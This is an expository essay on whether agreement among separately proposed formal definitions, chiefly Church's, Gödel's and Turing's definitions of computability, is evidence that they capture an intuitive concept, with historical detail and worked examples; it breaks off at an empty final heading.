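# When independent definitions agree: convergence as evidence that a formal concept is right

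## What it means for separate definitions to agree

Mathematicians and scientists often start from an idea that people already use loosely, such as computation, randomness or information, and try to define it exactly. Sometimes several people do this separately, by different methods, and later find that their definitions are equivalent. Many have taken such agreement as a sign that the definitions capture the idea. In the best-known case, the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each defined in 1936 what it means for a function to be calculable by rote. Their definitions look nothing alike but cover exactly the same functions.

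In 1872 Richard Dedekind and Georg Cantor each published a definition of the real numbers, the numbers that mark every point on a continuous line, including those such as √2 that no fraction equals. Dedekind defined a real number as a cut, a division of all the fractions into a lower set and an upper set. Cantor defined it using a sequence of fractions that get ever closer together, such as 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414. Cuts and sequences are different objects, but one can match them so that sums, products and order come out the same. Chen (2026), in *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*, quotes the philosopher John Burgess as saying that two analysts who want to collaborate need not check whether they learned the same definition.

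The agreement between Dedekind's and Cantor's definitions suggests that neither was just one mathematician's idiosyncrasy, but it doesn't show that they describe the line correctly. Both rule out infinitely small distances, which Leibniz and many after him had used freely, and in the 1960s Abraham Robinson built a rigorous number system that contains them. Two definitions that share an assumption will agree on it whether or not it is true of the line people had in mind.

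### Formalization, target concept and extension

A formalization is a precise mathematical definition proposed for an informal idea, called its target concept. Church and Turing's target was the effectively calculable function, one whose values a person can work out by an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for such a method. It must consist of finitely many exact instructions, give the result in finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake, be something a person could carry out with only paper and pencil, and require no insight or ingenuity. The last condition keeps the concept informal because it leaves ingenuity undefined.

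The claim that a formalization matches its target is substantive and needs support. Emil Post, who published his own formalization in 1936, objected that presenting the match as a definition, as Church had done, "blinds us to the need of its continual verification."

A formalization can be too wide, including things that don't belong, or too narrow, leaving out things that do. It is easy to see that Turing's isn't too wide, because the program of a Turing machine (his idealized computing device) is a list of instructions that a person could follow by rote. The dispute is over whether it is too narrow, which it would be if a person could calculate by rote some function that no Turing machine can compute.

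The extension of a definition is the set of things it picks out, and two definitions are coextensive when they pick out the same things. Coextensive definitions may still differ in meaning. "Triangle with three equal sides" and "triangle with three equal angles" are coextensive, but one is about lengths and the other about angles, and it takes a proof to show that they always pick out the same triangles. Among four-sided figures, neither equal sides nor equal angles guarantees the other, since a rhombus can have unequal angles and a rectangle can have unequal sides. Definitions that agree on every triangle can therefore disagree when extended to other figures, because they differ in meaning.

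The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Church's thesis and Turing's thesis as extensionally equivalent for functions of positive integers. It still counts them as two theses, because Turing's concerns computing machines and Church's does not. Church dealt only with functions of positive integers, while Turing meant his account to cover functions of real numbers as well.

### The argument from agreement

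Convergence is the fact that separately proposed formalizations turn out to be equivalent, either exactly or within some stated tolerance. The inference from convergence to the claim that the formalizations have captured their target is the confluence argument. The name comes from Robin Gandy, Turing's student, who wrote of an "argument by confluence" in 1988. Chen gives a template for arguments of this type: the equivalence of the definitions "constitutes evidence for" something, and the template leaves the something blank. With the usual conclusion filled in, and with a step that people tend to leave unspoken written out, the argument runs like this:

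1. Several people separately proposed formalizations of one target concept.
2. Those formalizations are equivalent.
3. If the formalizations had missed the target, they would probably have missed it in different ways, and so would not be equivalent.
4. Therefore they have probably captured the target.

For computability, the equivalence of the definitions is an undisputed theorem, and who proposed each one, and how separately, is a matter of history. People disagree about the assumption that any mistakes would have differed from one definition to another. "What excludes the case of a systematic error?" the logician Georg Kreisel asked in 1965. Equivalence shows only that the definitions are either all right or all wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich call the argument from equivalence "weak" for this reason, and Elliott Mendelson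 called it "not conclusive". Arbital's online explainer *Church-Turing thesis* describes the same equivalence as "massive evidence in favor of both" definitions. These verdicts differ largely because people disagree about how likely a shared mistake is, and a simple probability model can put numbers on that.

Kreisel's worry is borne out by at least one real case. Logicians of the 1920s and 1930s studied the primitive recursive functions, which are built from a few trivial functions by rules such as computing each value from the one before. Rózsa Péter proved in 1935 that several richer rules, such as letting each value depend on all the earlier values, produce no additional functions. *Confluence and Classification* (Chen 2024) cites her result as an example of how a class of functions can stay the same despite attempts to enlarge it. But the class leaves out some calculable functions. In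 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann had already described a function that is not primitive recursive, though anyone can calculate it by rote, given time. Several definitions therefore agreed on a class that was too narrow, and someone who knew only Péter's result might have mistaken it for the class of all calculable functions.

Péter's definitions show that the number of equivalent definitions is little evidence that a concept is right until one knows how the definitions are related. Hers were variations on a single idea, so the case does not show that very different approaches would make the same mistake.

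### What the agreement is evidence for

Chen's blank matters because people fill it in differently, often without noticing. In 1936, Church took equivalence as evidence of correctness. He argued that the agreement between two "widely different" and "equally natural" definitions added to the reasons for thinking that they characterized effective calculability as generally as the ordinary understanding of it allows. That conclusion makes sense only if there is a reasonably definite concept to capture.

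Stephen Kleene, Church's student, drew a different conclusion from a longer list of equivalences in 1952, calling the agreement "a strong indication that this class is fundamental." Kleene also believed that Church was right about calculability, but a class of functions can be fundamental in mathematics whether or not it matches an idea people already had. Chen distinguishes evidence that something "has been done correctly" from evidence that it can be done fruitfully. Set theorists reason in the second way about weakly compact cardinals, a type of very large infinite number with many equivalent definitions. Hardly anyone had a prior informal idea of these cardinals for the definitions to match, but Chen reports that Akihiro Kanamori and Menachem Magidor took the equivalences as "good evidence for the naturalness and efficacy of the concept."

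Matthew Foreman's 2010 work on measure-preserving transformations is an even cleaner case. These are, roughly, ways of rearranging the points of a line segment that leave the size of every region unchanged. Mathematicians had found that the same properties are typical under two natural ways of arranging all such transformations into a space. Foreman proposed that any two suitable arrangements would be equivalent in this way, and then had to define "suitable" and "equivalent". According to Chen, mathematical considerations settled almost every choice. For example, Foreman dropped one strict reading of "equivalent" because it allowed easy counterexamples. The agreement between the two arrangements had opened a line of research, and there was no everyday notion that the definitions had to match.

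Some philosophers would go further and, at least for certain concepts, stop judging a definition by whether it captures the intuitive conception. *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness* (2016) argues for this in the case of randomness.

Agreement can also support the more modest conclusion that a result does not depend on how someone chose to write things down. Chen calls this coding invariance and borrows an example from Udi Boker and Dershowitz that shows what can go wrong without it. The problem is to decide whether a network of towns and roads has a route that visits every town exactly once. No known method does this quickly for every large network. But if the description of the network lists the towns in the order of such a route whenever one exists, a single pass down the list gives the answer, because there is a route exactly when each town has a road to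 the next. Whoever wrote the list already had to solve the problem, and may have to solve it again if one road is added.

If a result stays the same when one sensible encoding is replaced by another, it is less likely to be an artifact of the encoding. Kurt Gödel made a similar point in 1946, when he attributed the importance of Turing's concept largely to its "not depending on the formalism chosen." But this stability does not show that a definition is correct. The primitive recursive functions have it too, and they do not include all the calculable functions.

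### How closely definitions can agree

So far "equivalent" has mostly meant that two definitions pick out exactly the same things. Many celebrated agreements are looser than that, and some are hardly agreements at all. From strongest to weakest:

| Strength of agreement | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The same set exactly | Church's definition and Turing's cover the same functions of positive integers. |
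| The same up to an additive constant | If one changes the programming language, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text shifts by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the text. |
| The same up to a polynomial | A machine with one tape needs roughly *t*² steps, at worst, for what a machine with several tapes does in *t*. |
| The same numbers in some situations only | Boltzmann's entropy and Gibbs's nearly coincide for a gas in equilibrium and part ways while the gas is still spreading out. |
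| A shared name and nothing more | Some measures of "complexity" give a random string of digits the highest score, and others give it almost none. |

Whether a tolerance is harmless depends on the use. An additive constant of a thousand bits is negligible for a text of a billion bits, but not for a text of fifty. A polynomial difference can be large in practice, but it is small compared with an exponential one. For an input of size 100, *n*³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Agreement up to a polynomial may be enough to identify which problems are hopeless for large inputs, but it would be of little use to an engineer who needs a program to finish by a deadline.

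People usually state the polynomial case with a qualifier that can make it circular. Michael Sipser writes in a textbook Chen quotes that "all reasonable deterministic computational models are polynomially equivalent" (a model is deterministic if each step fixes the next). If we call a model unreasonable only because it breaks the equivalence, the claim becomes true by definition and is no longer evidence of anything. We need another reason to exclude the model, such as that a single step would take an unlimited amount of physical work.

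### Two questions for every case

Definitions are independent to the extent that they rest on different assumptions, so that an error in one need not recur in the others. Having different authors is not enough, since people with the same training may well make the same mistake. Kleene counted the equivalence of Church's definition with its own close variants as evidence, but "of less weight" than the agreement of widely different notions.

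Penelope Maddy has raised the same objection to a more recent claim. Gödel's constructible universe is a collection of sets built in stages, each adding the sets that can be defined from earlier ones in a standard logical language. Juliette Kennedy, Magidor and Jouko Väänänen proved that many stronger languages produce the same collection, and Kennedy took this as evidence for something like a Church-Turing thesis. Maddy replied, in a passage Chen quotes, that for the parallel to hold, the languages would have to be "as conceptually distinct, as independently motivated" as the definitions of computability. She thought it "a stretch" to say they were.

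Definitions can also lose some of their independence after they are proposed, because people repair the ones that fail to agree. In 1993 Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani defined a quantum version of the Turing machine and set no limit on the numbers that govern its steps. Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang then showed that such machines could decide questions that no ordinary Turing machine can, because the digits of those numbers can encode the answers. In their 1997 version Bernstein and Vazirani allowed only numbers that are themselves efficiently computable, and, as Chen recounts, their choices kept what the machines can compute in agreement with Turing's definition. The repair was sensible, but they made it knowing what the definition ought to agree with, so its agreement with Turing's about what is computable is weaker evidence than if the first version had agreed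 without repair.

What an equivalence proof shows also depends on whether there was a separate reason to think that one of the definitions was right. The most direct reason would be a conceptual analysis, which argues from the features of the target concept to the formal definition without comparing definitions. Turing offered one, based on what a person does when calculating by rote. Kennedy uses the term "grounding" for this, meaning that one of the equivalent definitions stands out as plainly adequate. Equivalent definitions are all right or all wrong together, which was Kreisel's reason for doubt. But once there are good grounds for accepting one of them, their equivalence extends those grounds to the rest.

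## Computability: how three definitions came to coincide

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann called the decision problem, or *Entscheidungsproblem*, the main problem of mathematical logic. They wanted an effective method for deciding whether any given formula of first-order logic, roughly the logic of "and", "not", "all" and "some", is provable. Hilbert and Paul Bernays already had a method for the part of logic without "all" and "some", and Hilbert and Ackermann expected to find one for the whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy told an audience at about the same time not to expect any such system of rules.

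To prove Hilbert right, somebody only had to produce the method, and others could check that it worked. Hardy's view was harder to prove because it was a claim about every possible method, including those nobody had thought of yet, so one first had to define what a method is.

Church (1936), in *An Unsolvable Problem of Elementary Number Theory*, gave an example of the kind of problem the paper addresses: find an effectively calculable function *f* such that *f*(*n*) = 2 exactly when some positive integers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ. Church remarked that the problem becomes trivial without the condition that *f* be effectively calculable. This is because some function has those values whether or not anybody can work them out.

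### An early candidate that was too narrow

The primitive recursive functions, the class that Péter's richer rules did not enlarge, were a natural place to start. The simplest are zero, the successor function (which adds one) and functions that return one of their inputs. Others are built by feeding the output of one function into another, or by recursion, which defines a function by its value at 0 and a rule for getting the value at *k* + 1 from *k* and the value at *k*. Addition, multiplication and powers can all be defined this way, and anyone can calculate such a function by rote, working up from 0.

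Shen (2020), in *Mathematical works of Vladimir A. Uspensky*, traces the counterexample to a talk that Hilbert gave in 1925. Hilbert described a sequence of operations in which each one repeats the one before: φ₁ is addition, φ₂ multiplication, φ₃ taking powers, φ₄ stacking powers into a tower, and so on. Three equations define them all:

φ₁(*a*, *b*) = *a* + *b*

φₙ₊₁(*a*, 1) = *a*

φₙ₊₁(*a*, *b* + 1) = φₙ(*a*, φₙ₊₁(*a*, *b*))

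With *a* and *b* both equal to 3, the first four operations give 6, 9, 27 and 7,625,597,484,987. The fifth gives a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 3s. Each operation is primitive recursive when *n* is fixed. But if *n* is also an input, the function requires more and more nested recursions as *n* grows, and a primitive recursive definition has only a fixed number of them. Ackermann used this three-input function in 1928 to show that the class of primitive recursive functions is too narrow.

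The class also fails for a more general reason. One can list all the primitive recursive definitions of functions with one input, *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, and then define *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1. Anyone can calculate *g* by finding the *n*th definition, working out its value at *n* and adding one. But *g* differs from every *f*ₙ at *n*, so it isn't on the list. This argument, called diagonalization, works against any definition whose functions always give an answer and can all be listed mechanically, so it seemed to threaten later definitions of computability too.

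### One sum in three systems

Church's definition grew out of a notation. Mathematicians often write *x*² + 1 both for a number that depends on *x* and for the function that turns *x* into it, and Church wrote λ*x*[*x*² + 1] when he meant the function. To apply it to 3, one puts 3 in place of *x*. Kleene (1981), in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory*, explained that one gets the lambda calculus by stripping away everything else, so that formulas contain only variables, λ and the application of one formula to another. The numbers then have to come back as formulas, and Church chose these:

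1 = λ*fx*.*f*(*x*)

2 = λ*fx*.*f*(*f*(*x*))

3 = λ*fx*.*f*(*f*(*f*(*x*)))

The numeral for *n* means "apply *f* to *x*, *n* times". The successor function is S = λ*nfx*.*f*(*n*(*f*, *x*)), which adds one more *f* in front. Applied to 2, it becomes λ*fx*.*f*(2(*f*, *x*)) and then λ*fx*.*f*(*f*(*f*(*x*))), which is 3. Addition is λ*mn*.*n*(S, *m*), which applies S *n* times starting from *m*, so 2 + 3 becomes S(S(S(2))) and then 5. A function is λ-definable if some formula, applied to the numeral for each input, becomes the numeral for the right output.

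The general recursive functions came from the French logician Jacques Herbrand, who wrote to Gödel about them in 1931. As Gödel reported it, Herbrand's idea was to accept any set of equations that has exactly one function as its solution. In lectures at Princeton in 1934 Gödel added a restriction: for each input, one must be able to deduce exactly one value from the equations, using only two rules, which are to put numbers for variables and to replace equals by equals. The restriction matters, because László Kalmár later found equations that have a single solution which nobody can compute, as Shen notes. For addition of positive integers, two equations are enough:

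*f*(*x*, 1) = S(*x*)

*f*(*x*, S(*y*)) = S(*f*(*x*, *y*))

We can deduce from these equations that *f*(2, 1) = 3, so *f*(2, 2) = S(3) = 4 and *f*(2, 3) = S(4) = 5. Ackermann's function qualifies because its definition is already a set of equations of this kind.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, described a machine that has a finite number of internal states and scans a paper tape one square at a time. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table lists what to print or erase, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. Turing's own examples print endless sequences of 0s and 1s. In lectures in 1941, Kleene adapted the machines to ordinary functions by writing each input as a row of strokes and letting the machine stop when it has the answer. The following machine, in Kleene's style, adds two positive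 integers written as rows of strokes with one blank square between them. It starts in state A on the leftmost stroke.

| State | If it scans a stroke | If it scans a blank |
|---|---|---|
| A | move right, stay in A | print a stroke, move right, go to B |
| B | move right, stay in B | move left, go to C |
| C | erase the stroke and stop | (never happens) |

Given two strokes and three strokes, the machine fills the gap, which makes six, and erases the last one, which leaves five.

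Turing also wrote out the table of a universal machine, which can do the work of any other machine when given a coded copy of that machine's table on its tape. Emil Post described much the same set-up in *Finite combinatory processes*, with a person in place of the machine. Post's worker has an endless row of boxes and can mark the current box, erase its mark, move one box left or right, or check whether the current box is marked.

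Church and Turing each used their definitions to prove that the decision problem is unsolvable, as Hardy had believed. Turing showed how to construct, for any machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when the machine ever prints a 0. A method for deciding provability could therefore be used to determine whether any given machine ever prints a 0, and Turing had already proved that no machine can do that.

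### Each system imitates the others

All three systems can add, as one would expect, but proving that they compute the same functions requires showing that each can simulate any calculation in another. Turing outlined such a proof for his machines and the lambda calculus in an appendix dated 28 August 1936.

Going from formulas to machines takes only a systematic search. Turing's machine writes out, one after another, all the formulas that the given formula can turn into, and compares each with the numerals for the possible answers. When it finds a match, it prints the corresponding digit.

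In the other direction, one codes the machine's complete configuration at a given moment (what is on the tape, which square the machine is scanning and what state it is in) as a single number. The machine's table then becomes a fixed arithmetical function that takes each configuration's number to the next, and a λ-formula defines this function. Church's numeral *n* applies a function *n* times, so applying it to that formula and the starting number gives the number for the configuration after *n* steps. A further formula picks out the steps at which the machine printed a digit.

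In *Computability and λ-definability*, Turing (1937) proved that every λ-definable function is computable by a machine and that every function computable by a machine is general recursive. Church and Kleene had already proved that every general recursive function is λ-definable. Together, these three results show that the three definitions are equivalent.

The most useful tool for such proofs is the normal form theorem from Kleene (1936), in *General recursive functions of natural numbers*. In its later and tidier version, the theorem is that one can write every general recursive function φ as

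φ(*x*) = *U*(μ*y* *T*(*e*, *x*, *y*))

Here *e* is a code number for the equations that define φ, and *y* is a code number for a written-out calculation. *T*(*e*, *x*, *y*) is true when *y* codes a correct and finished calculation of φ(*x*) from those equations. The symbol μ*y* means "the least *y* such that", which is found by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until a number works. *U* then extracts the answer from that number. Both *T* and *U* are primitive recursive, so the primitive recursive functions lacked only one search with no limit fixed in advance.

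Kleene observed that the method also applies to the other definitions. If *e* codes a machine table or a λ-formula instead of a set of equations, the calculation to be checked is different, but the checking is still primitive recursive. Any system in which a calculation is a finite series of steps that can be checked in this way will give functions inside the same class. This makes the agreement less mysterious, and perhaps less impressive, because a shared assumption about what a step is explains much of it.

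Church had argued along these lines in 1936: if every step of a calculation is recursive, so is the function as a whole. The philosopher Wilfried Sieg, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis*, complained that "the crucial interpretive step is not argued for at all". Gandy thought it conceivable that mathematicians would one day find a new kind of rule whose steps are not recursive. Church knew of the possibility but didn't take it very seriously, writing to the Polish logician Józef Pepis that a calculable but non-recursive function would imply "the discovery of an utterly new principle of logic." Such a discovery would be surprising, but that doesn't prove it impossible. Turing's analysis of a person calculating addressed this gap directly.

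### Princeton, Cambridge and New York

When Church introduced his numerals, he had no idea that the lambda calculus might cover every calculable function. He had formulas for the successor and for addition. Kleene, then his doctoral student, needed one for the predecessor, which subtracts one. This was hard because a numeral only repeats an operation and cannot undo it. Kleene found the answer in a dentist's office in early 1932. His method starts with the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeatedly replaces (*a*, *b*, *c*) with (*b*, *c*, *c* + 1), which gives (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 5) and so on. After *n* rounds the first entry is *n* − 1, except that it is 1 when *n* is 1. When Kleene showed him this, Church said he had just about convinced himself that no such formula existed.

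Kleene went on to find lambda calculus formulas for every calculable function that he and Church could think of. This is a different kind of evidence from an equivalence proof, because each function was a test that the lambda calculus could have failed. Church had expected it to fail at least one.

By the autumn of 1933 Church was proposing that the λ-definable functions are all the effectively calculable ones. Kleene tried to refute him by diagonalization, but gave up almost at once and became "overnight a supporter of the thesis." Some λ-formulas never yield a number, and no mechanical procedure can identify them, so none can list exactly the formulas that always yield one. If one lists all the formulas instead, the diagonal function may have no value at its own place in the list, and there is no contradiction. The same argument had already shown that the primitive recursive functions leave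 out some calculable functions. Its failure against the λ-definable functions tells us more than another variant of the definition would have.

Gödel, who had just arrived in Princeton, considered Church's proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church offered to prove that λ-definability included any definition Gödel could suggest that seemed even partly satisfactory, in effect making a prediction before he knew what the rival definition would be. Gödel presented general recursiveness the following spring, though he doubted that it covered every possible recursion. Church and Kleene then proved it equivalent to λ-definability.

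These definitions were not fully independent, because the Princeton group was close-knit. Zach, in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, describes how Church and his students studied Gödel's 1931 paper and how Gödel influenced them in person. Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, another of Church's students, wrote up the notes of Gödel's 1934 lectures. Church credited Kleene with the main changes he made to Gödel's definition, so one of the people who proved the definitions equivalent had also helped to shape one of them. Still, the ideas had different origins. Church had wanted a clearer notation for functions, while Herbrand was generalizing a way of defining functions that goes back to Dedekind, and Gödel put forward his definition while rejecting Church's.

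Turing's definition is better evidence of convergence because he could hardly have adjusted his machines to fit the lambda calculus. He worked in Cambridge and, according to Kleene, learned of the Princeton results only when he was ready to send off his manuscript, which the journal received on 28 May 1936.

Post was at the City College of New York and submitted his paper that October. Kleene considered it independent of Turing's work but not of the work at Princeton, and Post himself wrote that he expected his formulation to be equivalent to recursiveness. But Post had gone much further on his own in the early 1920s, when he devised what he called normal systems, whose rules remove a string of symbols from the front of a text and add another at the end, and argued that their decision problem is unsolvable. He wrote an account of this in about 1941, which appeared in 1965.

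By a generous count, the Princeton logicians, Turing, and Post (in the 1920s) made three separate starts. All of them began from modern symbolic logic, in which a proof is a string of marks transformed by fixed rules, so it is perhaps natural that they all thought of calculation in the same way.

Church put his argument from the agreement of definitions in a footnote, and in the main text he doubted how far anyone can justify a formal definition of an intuitive notion. By 1952 Kleene could add Turing's machines, Post's systems and a further definition of Gödel's to the list of equivalent definitions. He also pointed out that every calculable function anyone had examined belonged to the class they define, and that all the known ways of making new calculable functions from old ones produced only functions in that class.

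A longer list of equivalent definitions isn't proportionally stronger evidence, because the later contributors knew which class of functions they ought to arrive at. Still, Andrei Kolmogorov suggested that a later equivalence could count as a justification of the earlier definitions. His student Vladimir Uspensky had proved in 1952 that Kolmogorov's model of an algorithm was equivalent to the earlier ones, and Kolmogorov's reason was that his model made the idea of an algorithm especially clear.

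### What mathematicians use the equivalence for

Most people who rely on these theorems today use them for purposes other than finding out what calculability is. One use is to guess that the next reasonable system will be equivalent too, which Chen calls a conjecture heuristic. For example, Stephen Wolfram conjectured that certain cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change by a simple fixed rule, can carry out any computation. Others later proved this for one of them, Rule 110. Wolfram could make the conjecture without taking a view on whether Turing's definition is correct.

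A more common use is to save labour. Writing out a Turing machine for anything complicated is tedious, and hardly anyone does it. In his textbook on computability and randomness, André Nies says he will describe procedures informally and assume that Turing programs for them exist. Authors often call this "proof by Church's thesis". Hartley Rogers, who wrote a standard textbook, said that anyone who argues this way must be ready to supply the details if challenged.

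Chen thinks the label is misleading, and his examples are persuasive. A 1956 paper on machines with access to random events reasons informally throughout and never mentions the thesis. Noam Greenberg appeals to "some kind of Church-Turing thesis" in a theory of computation with infinitely many steps, where the definition has no ordinary human practice to match. These authors need to know that a formal version of their reasoning exists and that they could write it down. The equivalence theorems and long experience of translating between systems are enough for that. So the fact that mathematicians rely on "Church's thesis" every day is only weak evidence for it.

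### Real numbers and functions of functions

The equivalence theorems above all concern whole numbers, or things that can be coded as whole numbers. A person can write out a whole number in full and mechanically convert any sensible notation for it into any other. The digits of a typical real number never end, so a definition of computing with real numbers has to specify what it means to be given one. Turing intended to write a paper on functions of a real variable but never did.

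In computable analysis, which follows Turing's approach, a machine receives ever better approximations to a real number *x* and must produce ever better approximations to the answer. In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale proposed a machine that holds real numbers exactly and can add, multiply, divide or compare them in a single step. It can therefore check immediately whether *x* is 0. A machine that works from approximations can never confirm that *x* is 0, because a 1 may still follow after 0.000000. A Turing-style machine can compute square roots as accurately as one likes, but a Blum–Shub–Smale machine cannot produce them exactly for every positive *x*, because a finite series of additions, multiplications and divisions only gives a ratio of polynomials.

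Each definition therefore includes functions that the other leaves out. They can differ even on whole numbers, because a Blum–Shub–Smale machine may have any real constant built into its program, and the digits of that constant can encode answers that no Turing machine could find. Bernstein and Vazirani had to close the same loophole for quantum machines. The two definitions idealize different activities, and the Blum–Shub–Smale definition is still a sensible way to study algorithms that treat arithmetic on real numbers as exact.

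Something similar happens when the inputs are themselves functions. Suppose a program receives an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, which is a function from positions to digits, and can read as many digits as it needs. Kleene constructed an endlessly branching tree, with a mechanical rule for telling which branches belong to it, that has infinite paths but none that a machine can compute. A program can follow its input as directions through this tree, 0 for left and 1 for right, and stop when it leaves the tree. This program always stops if only computable sequences count as inputs, but it sometimes runs forever if every sequence counts. Whether it computes a function defined for all inputs therefore depends on which sequences count, and the idea of calculating by rote doesn't determine that.

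Jay and Vergara (2014), in *Confusion in the Church-Turing Thesis*, find a gap even between the original definitions. In the lambda calculus, formulas can take other formulas as inputs, but no formula can take any two fully simplified formulas and report whether they are the same. A Turing machine with both texts on its tape can compare them symbol by symbol. The lambda calculus can also make the comparison if the formulas are first coded as numerals, but no formula in it can do the coding. Jay and Vergara conclude that the two systems are not equivalent beyond numbers. One could reply that the comparison is unfair, since the Turing machine is given the text of a formula while the λ-formula is given only something it can apply. The theorem Turing proved in 1937 is unaffected, because it covers only functions of positive integers.

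## Why Turing's analysis convinced Gödel when equivalence had not

When Gödel rejected Church's proposal in Princeton, he suggested leaving effective calculability undefined, writing down axioms that "embody the generally accepted properties of this notion," and seeing what followed from them, according to a letter Church wrote in 1935.

Gödel had no such axioms to offer, and his own definition of 1934 didn't satisfy him either. Church stated his thesis in terms of recursiveness, although he noted that λ-definability would have served with little change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church* suggests that he was probably reacting to Gödel's doubts about λ-definability. By then Church and Kleene had proved that the two definitions cover the same functions, but as far as Kleene could tell, Gödel accepted the thesis only after Turing's formulation appeared.

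Gödel later endorsed Turing's definition in very strong terms. In a manuscript from the 1930s he called it correct "beyond any doubt", and in 1951 "most satisfactory". In a note published in 1965 he credited Turing with making possible "a precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system, namely any mechanical procedure for producing formulas. He also told the logician Hao Wang that nobody who understood the question and knew Turing's definition could choose a different concept. Gödel had a personal stake in the definition, because it let him extend his incompleteness theorem of 1931 from one system, that of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, to every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic.

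Church, too, found Turing's version more persuasive than his own. In his 1937 *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, he compared the three equivalent notions and said that Turing's had the advantage of making the match with the ordinary idea of effectiveness "evident immediately". Turing arrived at the same class of functions that Church had proposed to Gödel, so the reasons Turing gave for it must have changed Gödel's mind.

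### What the earlier definitions took for granted

Kreisel, who asked in 1965 what rules out a systematic error, also wrote that the support for Church's thesis "certainly does not consist in" the equivalence of different definitions. Mendelson wrote more mildly in 1990 that it is conceivable that all the equivalent definitions describe something "related to, but not identical with, effective computability." Neither remark identifies an error that the definitions might share, but Sieg's work on Church's argument suggests a possible one.

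The lambda calculus and Gödel's equations both treat calculation as a kind of derivation. One starts from a formula, applies simple rules repeatedly, and reads off the answer. Church put this idea in a general form in 1936, counting a function as effectively calculable if one can derive its values in some logic. His argument that all such functions are recursive depended on each step of the derivation being recursive. Hilbert and Bernays took the same approach in 1939, when they defined a calculable function as one whose values a person can derive in a logical calculus that meets certain "recursivity conditions".

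Church required each rule of the logic to be an effectively calculable operation, which is reasonable, since nobody could use the logic otherwise. He then wrote that he would "interpret this to mean" that each rule is a recursive operation. But this interpretation assumes that every effectively calculable operation is recursive, which is what he was trying to establish.

Sieg called the argument "semi-circular" and this step its "stumbling block". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first label too harsh, because Church never appealed to his own thesis to justify the step and only gave examples of logics whose rules are recursive. Oron Shagrir, in *Effective Computation by Humans and Machines*, also has some sympathy for Church, who had claimed only to offer a "positive justification" for choosing a definition. Shagrir agrees that a logic with non-recursive steps is hard to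 conceive, but adds that it takes an argument to conclude from this that no such logic exists. Church hadn't given one, whether or not his reasoning was circular.

Kreisel's worry would be justified if someone discovered the new kind of rule that Gandy thought conceivable. The lambda calculus and Gödel's equations would then both be missing the same functions, and their equivalence would not have revealed the gap. Dershowitz and Gurevich remarked in 2008 that such discoveries can take a long time. Church's proposal was then about seventy years old, and Newtonian mechanics had lasted much longer than that before physicists found it lacking.

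### A person with squared paper

Turing started from the person doing the calculating. In 1936 a "computer" was somebody who did sums for a living, and many thousands of people in business, government and research had that job. He wrote that the real question was what processes such a person could possibly carry out in computing a number, and he answered it by listing what the work involves once one ignores inessentials such as eating and breathing:

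- The person writes on paper divided into squares, with at most one symbol in each, as in a child's arithmetic book.
- There are finitely many different symbols. If there were infinitely many, some would differ so slightly that nobody could tell them apart.
- The person can take in only a limited number of squares at once, say *B*. We can't tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number and have to go through the digits bit by bit.
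- When the person looks at new squares, each is within some fixed distance, say *L* squares, of one already in view.
- The person changes one symbol at a time, and only in a square that is in view.
- The symbols in view and the person's current state of mind together settle what the person does next and what the next state of mind is.
- Only finitely many states of mind matter. Turing's reason was the same as for symbols: among infinitely many, some would be so close that the person would confuse them.

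Column addition fits this description. To add 478 and 256, a person looks at 8 and 6, writes 4 and carries 1, then moves one column to the left. Between columns, the person only has to remember whether there is a carry, so two states of mind are enough. There are a hundred possible pairs of digits, so a table of 200 entries covers what to do in any column, however long the numbers are.

Turing next replaced the person with a machine that works on a tape, reads up to *B* squares at once and moves up to *L* squares in one step. Each of the person's states of mind corresponds to an internal state of the machine, and the machine follows a table that lists what the person would have done. To add two numbers, we can write them on the tape column by column, with a blank square after each pair of digits for the answer. A machine that reads three squares at a time can then add them using the 200-entry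 table.

The last step is to use a machine that reads and moves only one square at a time. Its state has to record what it has just read, so it needs more states. In the addition example, it needs two states for the carry before it reads a column, twenty for the possible combinations of a carry and a first digit, and another twenty for the possible totals, from 0 to 19, while it moves to the blank square to write the answer. That makes 42 states, plus those it needs to start and finish. The same method works for any *B* and *L*, although the number of states can become enormous.

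Shagrir separates the argument into a thesis and a theorem. The thesis is that a person who calculates by rote must work within these limits. The theorem is that a Turing machine can compute any function a person can compute within them. Gandy said that Turing had "outlined a proof" of the theorem. Hardly anyone disputes the theorem, so most disagreement is about the thesis.

Unlike Church, Turing did not have to assume that the steps of a calculation are recursive. If his limits on what a person can do in one step are right, every possible kind of step is simple enough for a machine to carry out. A rule that people could follow by rote but machines couldn't would have to break one of these limits, for example by requiring someone to take in unlimited stretches of paper at a glance. This gives a doubter something definite to look for, which the equivalence of the definitions did not.

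Turing also used equivalence, as a second argument, in case readers found another definition more intuitive. He considered numbers whose digits one can derive one after another in Hilbert's version of first-order logic, and proved that they are exactly the numbers his machines can compute. Because he had chosen a particular logic, he could specify a machine that finds everything provable in it, so he did not need Church's unsupported premise.

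### Doubts about the person and the paper

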